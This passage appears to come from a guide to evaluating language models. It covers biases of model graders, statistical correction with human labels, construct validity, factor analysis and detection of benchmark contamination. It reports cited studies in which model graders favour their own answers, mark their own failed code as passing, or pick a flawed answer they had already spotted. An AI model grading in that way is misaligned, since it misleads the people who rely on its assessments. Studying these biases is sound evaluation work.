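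These values are rough. With only four systems, each swapped pair lowers tau by about 0.33, and the physicians rated two of the systems almost equal for accuracy. The physicians took a median of about two minutes per comparison, and the kappas between them ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. OpenEvidence, whose product came first, ran the survey, although researchers outside the company analysed the results.

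### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues had language models compare pairs of similar answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time, and otherwise usually chose whichever answer came first.

The best recent graders have almost no overall preference for the first or second answer. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a team that checked only repeatability would think it was an excellent grader.

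A grader with a small average gap can still reverse many verdicts when the order is swapped, since it may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of only 3.7 points in that study. But when *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four graders choose between two summaries, swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

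The bias also varies with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 4 points on MT-Bench. On the summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), there were 794 pairs for which it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and one for which it chose whichever came first.

The order in which a grader sees two pieces of work can even lead it to choose the flawed one when it is able to find the flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) pairs machine learning research with a copy that contains a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the sound version in one order and the flawed version in the other. In 92% of these cases, it had identified the flaw when explaining its correct choice.

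Grading each answer on its own removes the effect of answer order, but the order of the rubric's contents can still affect the grade. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing that order changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased grader in the study.

### Length

To test whether language model graders favor long answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each picked the padded version as better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 picked it 9% of the time.

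Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders on ordinary answers, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of them, and suggest that the bias towards longer answers has shrunk. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested some of the same models on padded answers, using a scale where positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete rather than padded, all five graders preferred it at least 88% of the time. The bias therefore persists in some graders, and a team can check its own grader by padding a few answers.

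### A model's own answers

A model that ranks its own answers first may be right to do so. To separate bias from quality, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from clinicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The measure of bias was

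average rank from the other seven models − rank from the answer's own model

On average, each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did. The mean difference was 1.22 places. It was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven models placed them at about 4.7.

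Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The models may be responding to a familiar style or a preferred kind of evidence. The results show that models disagree about their own answers, but not which model is right, because Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review.

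In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether models favor their own answers on coding problems, where running the code shows whether a solution is correct. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed solution as passing when it had written the solution itself as when an unrelated model had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. Such mistakes were rare for GPT-5, whose verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100.

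Other studies have found little or no such bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of it among leading graders, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect in a controlled test of three model families. The bias seems to depend on the model and the task, so a team has to measure it for its own grader.

### From wrong levels to wrong rankings

If a grader is too strict by the same amount with every model, its scores are too low but its ranking is still right. M-GATE's graders, for example, scored answers an average of 0.21 points lower than people did, which would not affect a comparison between models if the difference was the same for each. But a grader that favors particular models can change the ranking. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria, but GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly,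 especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness.

This makes it risky for the shop to write and grade replies with the same model. If the model wrongly believes that the 30 days start at purchase, it may write that in a reply and then pass the reply. Each time the engineers change the prompt to raise the pass rate, they also move the replies closer to that model's preferences. The shop could use the same model for both jobs by accident if its file doesn't name a grader, since the default with an OpenAI access key is GPT-5, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*.

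### Confident answers that are wrong or empty

Graders sometimes accept an answer because it looks good. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long clinical answers still got high scores after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems by itself, but the wrong solutions it was grading misled it. The improvement on JudgeBench suggests that newer graders make far fewer mistakes of this kind.

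The grading prompt can also make a grader too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and changed only the example verdicts in the prompt. When most of the examples were "yes", the measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by up to 26.8 points. When most were "no", the grader's verdicts stayed close to people's.

### Reducing the errors

Giving the grader a reference answer helps. GPT-4 made 14 errors in 20 trials, but 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading and 3 when the prompt included a solution it had produced separately. If the reference is wrong, though, the grader is likely to repeat the error.

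Narrow criteria reduce the role of opinion, as MKA's 96.2% agreement suggests. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with itemised rubrics than with pairwise comparison, although some remained even when the criteria were objective. Broad criteria may not help. Ansari and colleagues measured a bias of 1.22 places when graders had five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and 1.26 when they had none.

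When a model compares two answers, a team can run the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This stops the order from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of grading calls, and inconsistent verdicts count as ties even when one answer is better.

Another option is to take the majority vote of a panel of graders, which can correct one member's unusual preference but not a mistake that most members share. On a test of following instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though not free of bias. But in the study by Feng and colleagues, a panel's ranking had a correlation of only −0.07 with the physicians', worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

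Even with these remedies, a team needs people to mark some of the same answers to find out how good its grader is. Promptfoo suggests labelling 30 to 50 examples, rewording the rubric until the grader agrees with more than 90% of the labels, and then checking the grader on examples not used in the rewording. That target is easy to meet if nearly all the examples pass, so the sample should include plenty of failures. The measured agreement is also imprecise with so few examples.

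Many studies involve no human expert in validating the model that grades the answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found this in 13 of 49 studies. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should report whether they validated an automated grader and how well its grades agreed with those it was compared against.

### Correcting the pass rate with human labels

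Once a grader has reached some level of agreement, teams often stop using human markers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues for keeping them, and for treating the human verdicts as the thing to estimate and the model's verdicts as cheap additional data. Prediction-powered inference is one way to do this. People mark a random sample of answers that the model has also graded, and the average difference between the two sets of verdicts corrects the model's pass rate:

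corrected rate = model's pass rate − average of (model's verdict − human verdict)

This correction counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Unlike the earlier correction for grader error, it doesn't require separate estimates of how often correct and wrong answers pass.

Suppose the shop's grader passes 1,640 of 2,000 replies, or 82%. Staff and the grader then both mark another 200 replies chosen at random. The grader passes 12 that the staff fail and fails 4 that they pass, so it overstates the pass rate by (12 − 4)/200, or 4 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 82 − 4 = 78%.

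*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance, which has one part for the 2,000 model verdicts and another for the 200 differences:

SE² = 0.82 × 0.18/2,000 + (16/200 − 0.04²)/200

The standard error is 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 82%. These are the shop's options:

| Method | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 model verdicts | 82% | 0.9 points |
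| 200 human verdicts | 78% | 2.9 points |
| Both, with the correction | 78% | 2.2 points |

The model's verdicts alone give the narrowest interval, about 80% to 84%, but it excludes the best estimate. Staff would have to mark about 370 replies instead of 200 for human verdicts alone to be as precise as the corrected estimate.

The gain depends on the grader. If it disagreed with the staff on 40 of the 200 replies instead of 16, with the same average error, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and the shop would do better to ignore the grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refined version, PPI++, which gives the model's verdicts less weight when they add little information. It sets a minimum of 15 human labels, because the method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few.

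A small sample of expert labels can leave it unclear whether a model grader's result is right. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a product evaluation, used a model grader on 179 questions and found a gain of 10.0 points in how much the answers covered. After a correction based on expert labels, with a random core of only 22 questions, the estimate was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

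The human-marked sample must also come from the same model, and cover the same kind of question, as the answers whose grades it corrects. To compare two models, the shop's staff should therefore mark a random sample of replies from each.

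## Do the questions require the ability the suite is named after?

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, a pass rate can mislead when the questions don't require the ability the suite is named after, as with the legal questions that came with their source texts.

### Two ways to miss the target

A suite can cover too little of an ability, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Students take it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers, such as those in a company's accounts.

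Scores on a suite can also depend on something other than the ability it is named after, which adds what psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, describes an example from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. The question is about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model with no age bias can fail it by losing track of who did what.

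These faults need different fixes. Adding problems with larger numbers would widen AIME's coverage, but adding more BBQ questions of the same kind would only measure the same mixture more precisely. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing the unwanted skill separately, which for BBQ could mean asking equally complicated questions that involve no stereotype.

### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

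The review started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out most of the irrelevant ones. The 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability it is meant to measure, the choice of tasks, the scoring and the evidence for its conclusions.

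| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
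| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The counts are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52. The reviewers could judge only what each paper reported, and a benchmark with no written definition may still have good questions. The counts also exclude benchmarks that companies released without going through these conferences.

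The review makes eight recommendations and applies them to GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Names both the ability (informal reasoning) and the task (arithmetic word problems), but doesn't separate reading from logic |
| Measure only that ability | Also requires arithmetic; its developers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one |
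| Choose representative tasks | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the questions, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Has no secret reserve of questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reports several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compares itself with earlier sets of problems, but doesn't explain how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

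The review concludes that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but that treating its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" is a problem.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is any feature of the questions that lets a model pass without the skill. Multiple-choice options often contain one. Suppose the shop asks how long customers have to return a parcel and offers the options "never", "one hour", "ten years" and "30 days from delivery, if unused". Most people could choose correctly without seeing the question.

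Researchers can test whether models need the questions in a multiple-choice suite by deleting them and leaving only the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), and in most of their tests the models still did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The usual baseline of 25% for four options can therefore be too low. If a model scores 45% with the options alone and 85% with the questions included, the questions add 40 points, rather than the 60 suggested by a comparison with random guessing.

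A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it has one. It may also have worked out from the options what the question probably was, which takes some knowledge of the subject. But the experiment shows that passing doesn't require the skill, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model has it.

A model can also pass a test of definitions without being able to use the concepts it defines. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested models on both, using concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models nearly always gave good definitions but often failed to recognise or produce examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

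The name comes from the story of Potemkin's villages, which were supposedly only façades. A few questions are enough to test a student's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways, and an examiner can choose questions that reveal them. A student who can define a rhyme scheme, for example, can almost certainly spot one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same few questions may miss the problem, and the test won't be valid for models even if it is for people. The remedy is to include questions that require using the concept. The shop, for instance, could ask for the return deadline on a particular parcel instead of asking what the returns policy is.

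### Changing the question but keeping the skill

CheckList's invariance tests, which change a detail that shouldn't matter, also work on reasoning questions. A tester can change the names, the numbers or the wording, or add an irrelevant clause. If the model has the skill, its pass rate should stay about the same. Changing the layout is also an invariance test, but it mostly tests sensitivity to the prompt.

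The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. In one question, the model must work out how many bouncy balls would bring a collection of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings to 62 toys. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and sets conditions that keep the answer correct. The researchers generated 50 variants from each template, arranged the resulting 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models on them.

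The scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Scores also fell when the researchers made the questions longer, for example by adding another price band to a question about the cost of a phone call. That result is weaker evidence, because an extra price band requires an extra calculation.

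The largest drops came from adding irrelevant clauses. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut the score of one small model, Phi-3-mini, by more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models of the time were imitating steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

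### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

Some of the variation between sets was sampling error. Llama3-8B got 74 of the 100 original questions right, which gives a Wilson interval of 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 sets of variants ranged from about 69% to 81%. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that this range is no wider than chance would allow.

The same critique found that the variants could be harder than the originals. The template for the toy question draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200, so it can't reproduce the original, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Models make more addition errors with larger numbers. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three sums correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original.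 That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points that the model's score fell on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, although the estimate comes from a single template.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models scored significantly differently on the variants than on the original questions. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and after a correction for this, the difference was no longer significant for 4 of those 8 models.

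A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, because with only 100 original questions the test could easily miss a fall of a few points. But treating 21 models out of 25 as 21 separate pieces of evidence is also risky. All of them answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be easier than the variants, most models would do worse on the variants for the same reason.

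The cause seemed to differ among the models with a significant effect. When Microsoft's phi-2 wrote short programs to do the calculations, its score no longer dropped, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. Google's small gemma-2b stopped losing points when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities under a heading, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Długosz and colleagues found only two models for which they had no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. These are inferences from scores alone, and all 20 models are small and old by current standards.

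### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The drops in the kiwi result were far too large for statistical error to explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, examines whether the added clauses were irrelevant. Apple hadn't released its questions, so the post used new clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable person might take each clause into account.

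It kept only 117 of them. One clause it kept, in a question about a later total, says that Luis took three unpaid days off in February. One it rejected says that officials had reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change his score.

On the full set, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell much as scores had in the original study, where GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.0%. On the 117 clearly irrelevant clauses, they fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Both studies used the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its smaller drop on these clauses must come from the choice of clauses rather than an improvement in the model.

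However, the filter relies on a language model as judge, and if language models share a habit of using every number they see, the judge may call a clause ambiguous because it would make the same mistake. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and agreed poorly with GPT-5.5 (a kappa of 0.32). One model kept 12% of the clauses and the other kept 36%, but the drops were not statistically significant with either selection. People would have been better judges of what a person would find ambiguous. In the kiwi question, for example, most readers would probably answer 190, but someone used to school tests might wonder why the question mentions the small kiwis at all.

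The rerun is still good evidence that recent models can ignore a plainly irrelevant number in a simple word problem. It doesn't show whether they can do the same in harder mathematics, where a distracting detail may be more difficult to recognise.

### Reworded examinations

In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) applied the same idea to professional knowledge. They gave 60 models 30 sample certification exams for software testers, with 1,171 questions in total and a pass mark of 65%. Two models, an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, passed all 30.

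Only GPT-5 and Gemini were tested on the reworded questions. For each model, the researchers took 87 questions it had answered correctly and made up to six reworded versions of each, which gave 515 versions per model. A professional with an advanced certificate checked that the changes preserved the meaning. GPT-5 answered 482 correctly (93.6%) and Gemini answered 471 (91.5%).

| Change | GPT-5 errors | Gemini 3 Flash errors |
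|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced, with "none of the above" as the answer | 12 | 8 |

With about 86 questions per change, GPT-5 failed roughly 3% of the questions with synonyms and 14% of those with "none of the above". The last change arguably tests something new, because rejecting every option differs from recognising the right one. The prompt also told the models to choose the best options, which may have discouraged them from choosing "none of the above".

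Part of the 6.4- and 8.5-point drops from 100% could be an effect of selection, because the set contained only questions the model had already got right, so its score could only stay the same or fall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will get about 90 right, and if the tester asks those 90 again without changing a word, it will get about 81 right. Anyone who rewords only the questions a model has passed should also repeat the originals, and count only the difference between the two scores as an effect of the rewording.

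### Missing ability or ordinary unreliability?

A model that passes a question and fails a variant may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and apply it unreliably. One answer to each version can't show which. Suppose a tester asks each original question ten times and also tries ten variants of it:

| Original | Variants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The model depends on something specific to the original |
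| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | It has the skill but makes occasional mistakes |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 with small numbers, 4 of 10 with large ones | It can set up the problem but struggles with the arithmetic |

In the top row, the model may have memorised the original answer. How to interpret the bottom row depends on what counts as reasoning. The critics in ICLR Blogposts divide a word problem into turning the text into a series of operations and carrying those operations out, and they count only the first as reasoning. On that view, a model that adds badly can still reason well, and a fair test would give it a calculator. The shop should still count both kinds of mistake, because either can give a customer the wrong refund.

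Whether people would pass the same check is also in dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused by a change of names. Their critics reply that people who understand a method still forget to carry a digit or copy a number wrongly. Giving the variants to a class of schoolchildren would test both claims. Without human scores, a drop of a few points shows that a model is imperfect, but not that it reasons any less than a person does.

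People would probably struggle with some of the examination questions too. All 60 models in the study by Ul Haq and Cabot failed the same 15 questions. One of these asks for a typical input device in gaming and offers a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The official answer is the touch screen, but many human experts might choose the joystick. Their wrong answers would be better evidence of a flawed question than of a gap in their knowledge.

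The human comparison matters most for claims that models lack understanding. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often it fails on the variations that real users produce. If a shop's customers describe the same late parcel in 20 ways and the model gets 3 wrong, the shop has a problem even if its staff would do no better.

### What the pattern of scores can show

Testing a suite by varying its questions requires new questions. Researchers can also learn what a suite measures from existing results, if they have many models' scores on many tests.

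Researchers who use a factor model assume that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce the scores. In the simplest version, which has one factor, each test has a loading that measures how strongly its score depends on the factor. If all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would produce a correlation of 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations, then name each factor by looking at which tests load on it.

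Deciding what ability a factor represents is a judgment, and it can be wrong. Among primary-school children, shoe size and reading scores rise together because both increase with age. A factor model would find one strong factor behind them, but calling it reading ability would be a mistake. Similarly, scores on different language model tests can rise together because they all increase with model size, meaning the number of adjustable values a model contains.

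Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted an ordinary factor model to results on 19 sets of reasoning tasks. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Scores on this factor also rose with model size, so someone who called it "general reasoning" might partly be measuring how large the models were.

Kearns proposed a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores. It also uses an S-shaped curve, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. This produced two large factors instead of one dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. The curve seems to be the main reason, since a version with the curve but without size split the variance almost identically, at 41% and 37%. Including size did improve the balance between accuracy and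 simplicity on standard statistical criteria. The new method also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Item response theory, which examiners developed for human tests, does something similar for single questions. It extends the method that NIST used, in which the chance of a pass depends on a model's ability *θ* and a question's difficulty *b*, by adding the question's discrimination *a*:

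P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* describes a discriminating question as one that stronger models answer correctly much more often than weaker models. The parameter *a* measures how sharply a question discriminates. If *a* is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the result is weak evidence of either model's ability. A negative *a* means that stronger models fail more often, which may be a sign of a wrong answer key.

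The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. As *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) explains, an exploratory analysis uses only the table of passes and failures, without labels for what each question is meant to test. If the safety questions then group together, the grouping comes from the models' answers alone, not from what the question writers intended.

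BenchMIRT is an analysis of this kind, covering 100 models with downloadable weights, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. It found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. This is how strongly some of the benchmarks correlated with each, leaving out the sign for safety because the direction of a factor is arbitrary:

| Benchmark | Meant to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
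|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Absence of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Most benchmarks measured roughly what they were meant to. But scores on BBQ, which developers often use as a safety test, correlated mainly with general reasoning, as the question about the Uber suggests they might. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without addressing bias. The correlation doesn't prove that BBQ fails to detect bias, though, because models that reason better may also rely less on stereotypes.

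WMDP contains questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and models score better when they don't supply the dangerous answers. Weak models do well because they don't know the answers. The score is useful for judging whether a model could help an attacker, but it isn't evidence that the model is well behaved.

Even a benchmark that generally matches its name can include questions that mostly test something else. HarmBench's questions about copyright, such as a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, have much less to do with safety than its questions about phishing emails. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, and the harmless ones tend to test general reasoning. Separate pass rates for each group would be more informative than the average.

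The number of factors depends on which tests go into the analysis. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used eight safety benchmarks and 192 models and found three factors: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. It also found that about ten questions, chosen to suit each model, could replace several full benchmarks.

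Factor models miss a shortcut that every question in a suite contains, because the results still form one factor and the questions look like a consistent measure of a single ability. The BenchMIRT results also come from models released by March 2025, and newer models may show a different pattern. Repeating the analysis on them requires each model's result on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that testers publish this data routinely.

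## Had the model already seen the questions or the answers?

A model that always passes an original question but fails most variants of it may have been trained on the original. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people also publish benchmarks, answer keys and discussions of both. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in that training data. Researchers can find traces of it in several ways, but working out how many points it added to a score is much harder.

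### What can leak

Contamination takes several forms. Each could affect the shop's test case about the parcel that arrived on 3 March:

| What the training data contain | Example | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | The customer's message | The model is used to the wording and subject, but still has to find the answer |
| The question and answer | The message with "No, the return period ended on 2 April" | The model can repeat the answer without reading the policy |
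| A paraphrase or translation | The same exchange in German | The model can reuse the answer in English |
| A discussion of the solution | A blog post on how to count the 30 days | The model learns the step that makes the question hard |
| Near copies of the test | Thousands of invented messages about late parcels | The model gets practice in the format and the typical answers |

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test material gets into training data. Web crawlers pick up a benchmark's own files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its problems. The question-and-answer data that developers use in later training may resemble the benchmark. Some developers also include test questions on purpose.

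Near copies make a score misleading only to someone who reads it as a sign of general skill. A model that has practised on thousands of messages about returns will probably handle returns better, so the shop would be right to prefer it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two code benchmarks that found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Familiar problems may also be simpler, so exposure may not explain the whole gap.

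Sometimes the answer is in the prompt. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of SWE-bench which found that, for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was given in the issue text or its comments. This is a fault in the question rather than contamination, since the model doesn't need to have seen the answer in training.

### Looking for traces

Developers usually cut each test question into runs of consecutive words, search the training data for the same runs, and mark the question as "dirty" if they find enough of them. They then compare scores on the dirty and clean questions to estimate roughly how much the overlap raised the model's score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, report that Llama 3's developers estimated possible gains of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning.

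Searching the training data for a benchmark's text requires access to that data, which most developers keep secret. The search raises false alarms when a benchmark borrows public text, as SQuAD does with passages from Wikipedia, because the training data may contain the passage without the questions. It also misses paraphrases and translations. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) describes a tool that looks for rephrased copies, but the tool also needs the training data.

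An outsider can instead give the model the first half of a test question, ask it to continue, and compare the result with the real second half. This completion test needs only the model's output, but a match may only mean that the second half was easy to guess from the first. It also misses a model that has learned the answers but can't reproduce the questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids the guessing problem by showing the model no part of the questions the researchers are looking for. They tested four base models, which continue text and haven't yet been trained as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Most models would invent more questions in the same style. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions from the real test set, in order and with their answers. On HumanEval it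 also reproduced the misspelling "examble".

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. By that rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

Even this rule can raise false alarms. WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can produce the other without having been trained on it. The rule counted 13% to 14% of the test as leaked for all four models. It also misses many leaks. ERNIE reproduced just 6.1% of HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with longer tests, probably because only that version's own reference solutions counted as matches. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't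 trained on a test.

Token-probability tests check for signs that a model has memorized test questions, even if it doesn't recite them. The tester averages the log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in the questions, and an unusually high average suggests that the model has seen the questions before. This requires access to the probabilities. Plain, predictable text also gets a high average, so the tester needs to compare the result with the average for similar text that the model can't have seen.

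### Testing the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a contamination test with a known rate of false alarms. Many benchmark files list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file will not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other, but one that has memorised the file may do so.

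The tester first gets the model's probability for the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions many times and gets the probability of each shuffled version. The chance that a model without exposure would favour the published order this strongly is

*p* = (number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one + 1)/(number of shuffled versions + 1)

If the tester makes 99 shuffled versions and the model gives the published order a higher probability than any of them, *p* is 1/100. A much smaller *p* would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into 50 blocks and shuffled the questions within each. They then used a *t*-test to check whether, across the blocks, the published order was more probable than the average shuffled order.

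To try out the detection method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) on data that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven test sets that appeared ten or more times in the data and missed the three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

The test needs token probabilities, and it detects only copies that keep the published order. It can raise false alarms when the order carries meaning, as with numbered questions. Oren and colleagues suspected that this affected at least 14 of the MMLU files. When they tested five open models on eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on small open models with multilingual benchmarks and flagged all but one of the models.

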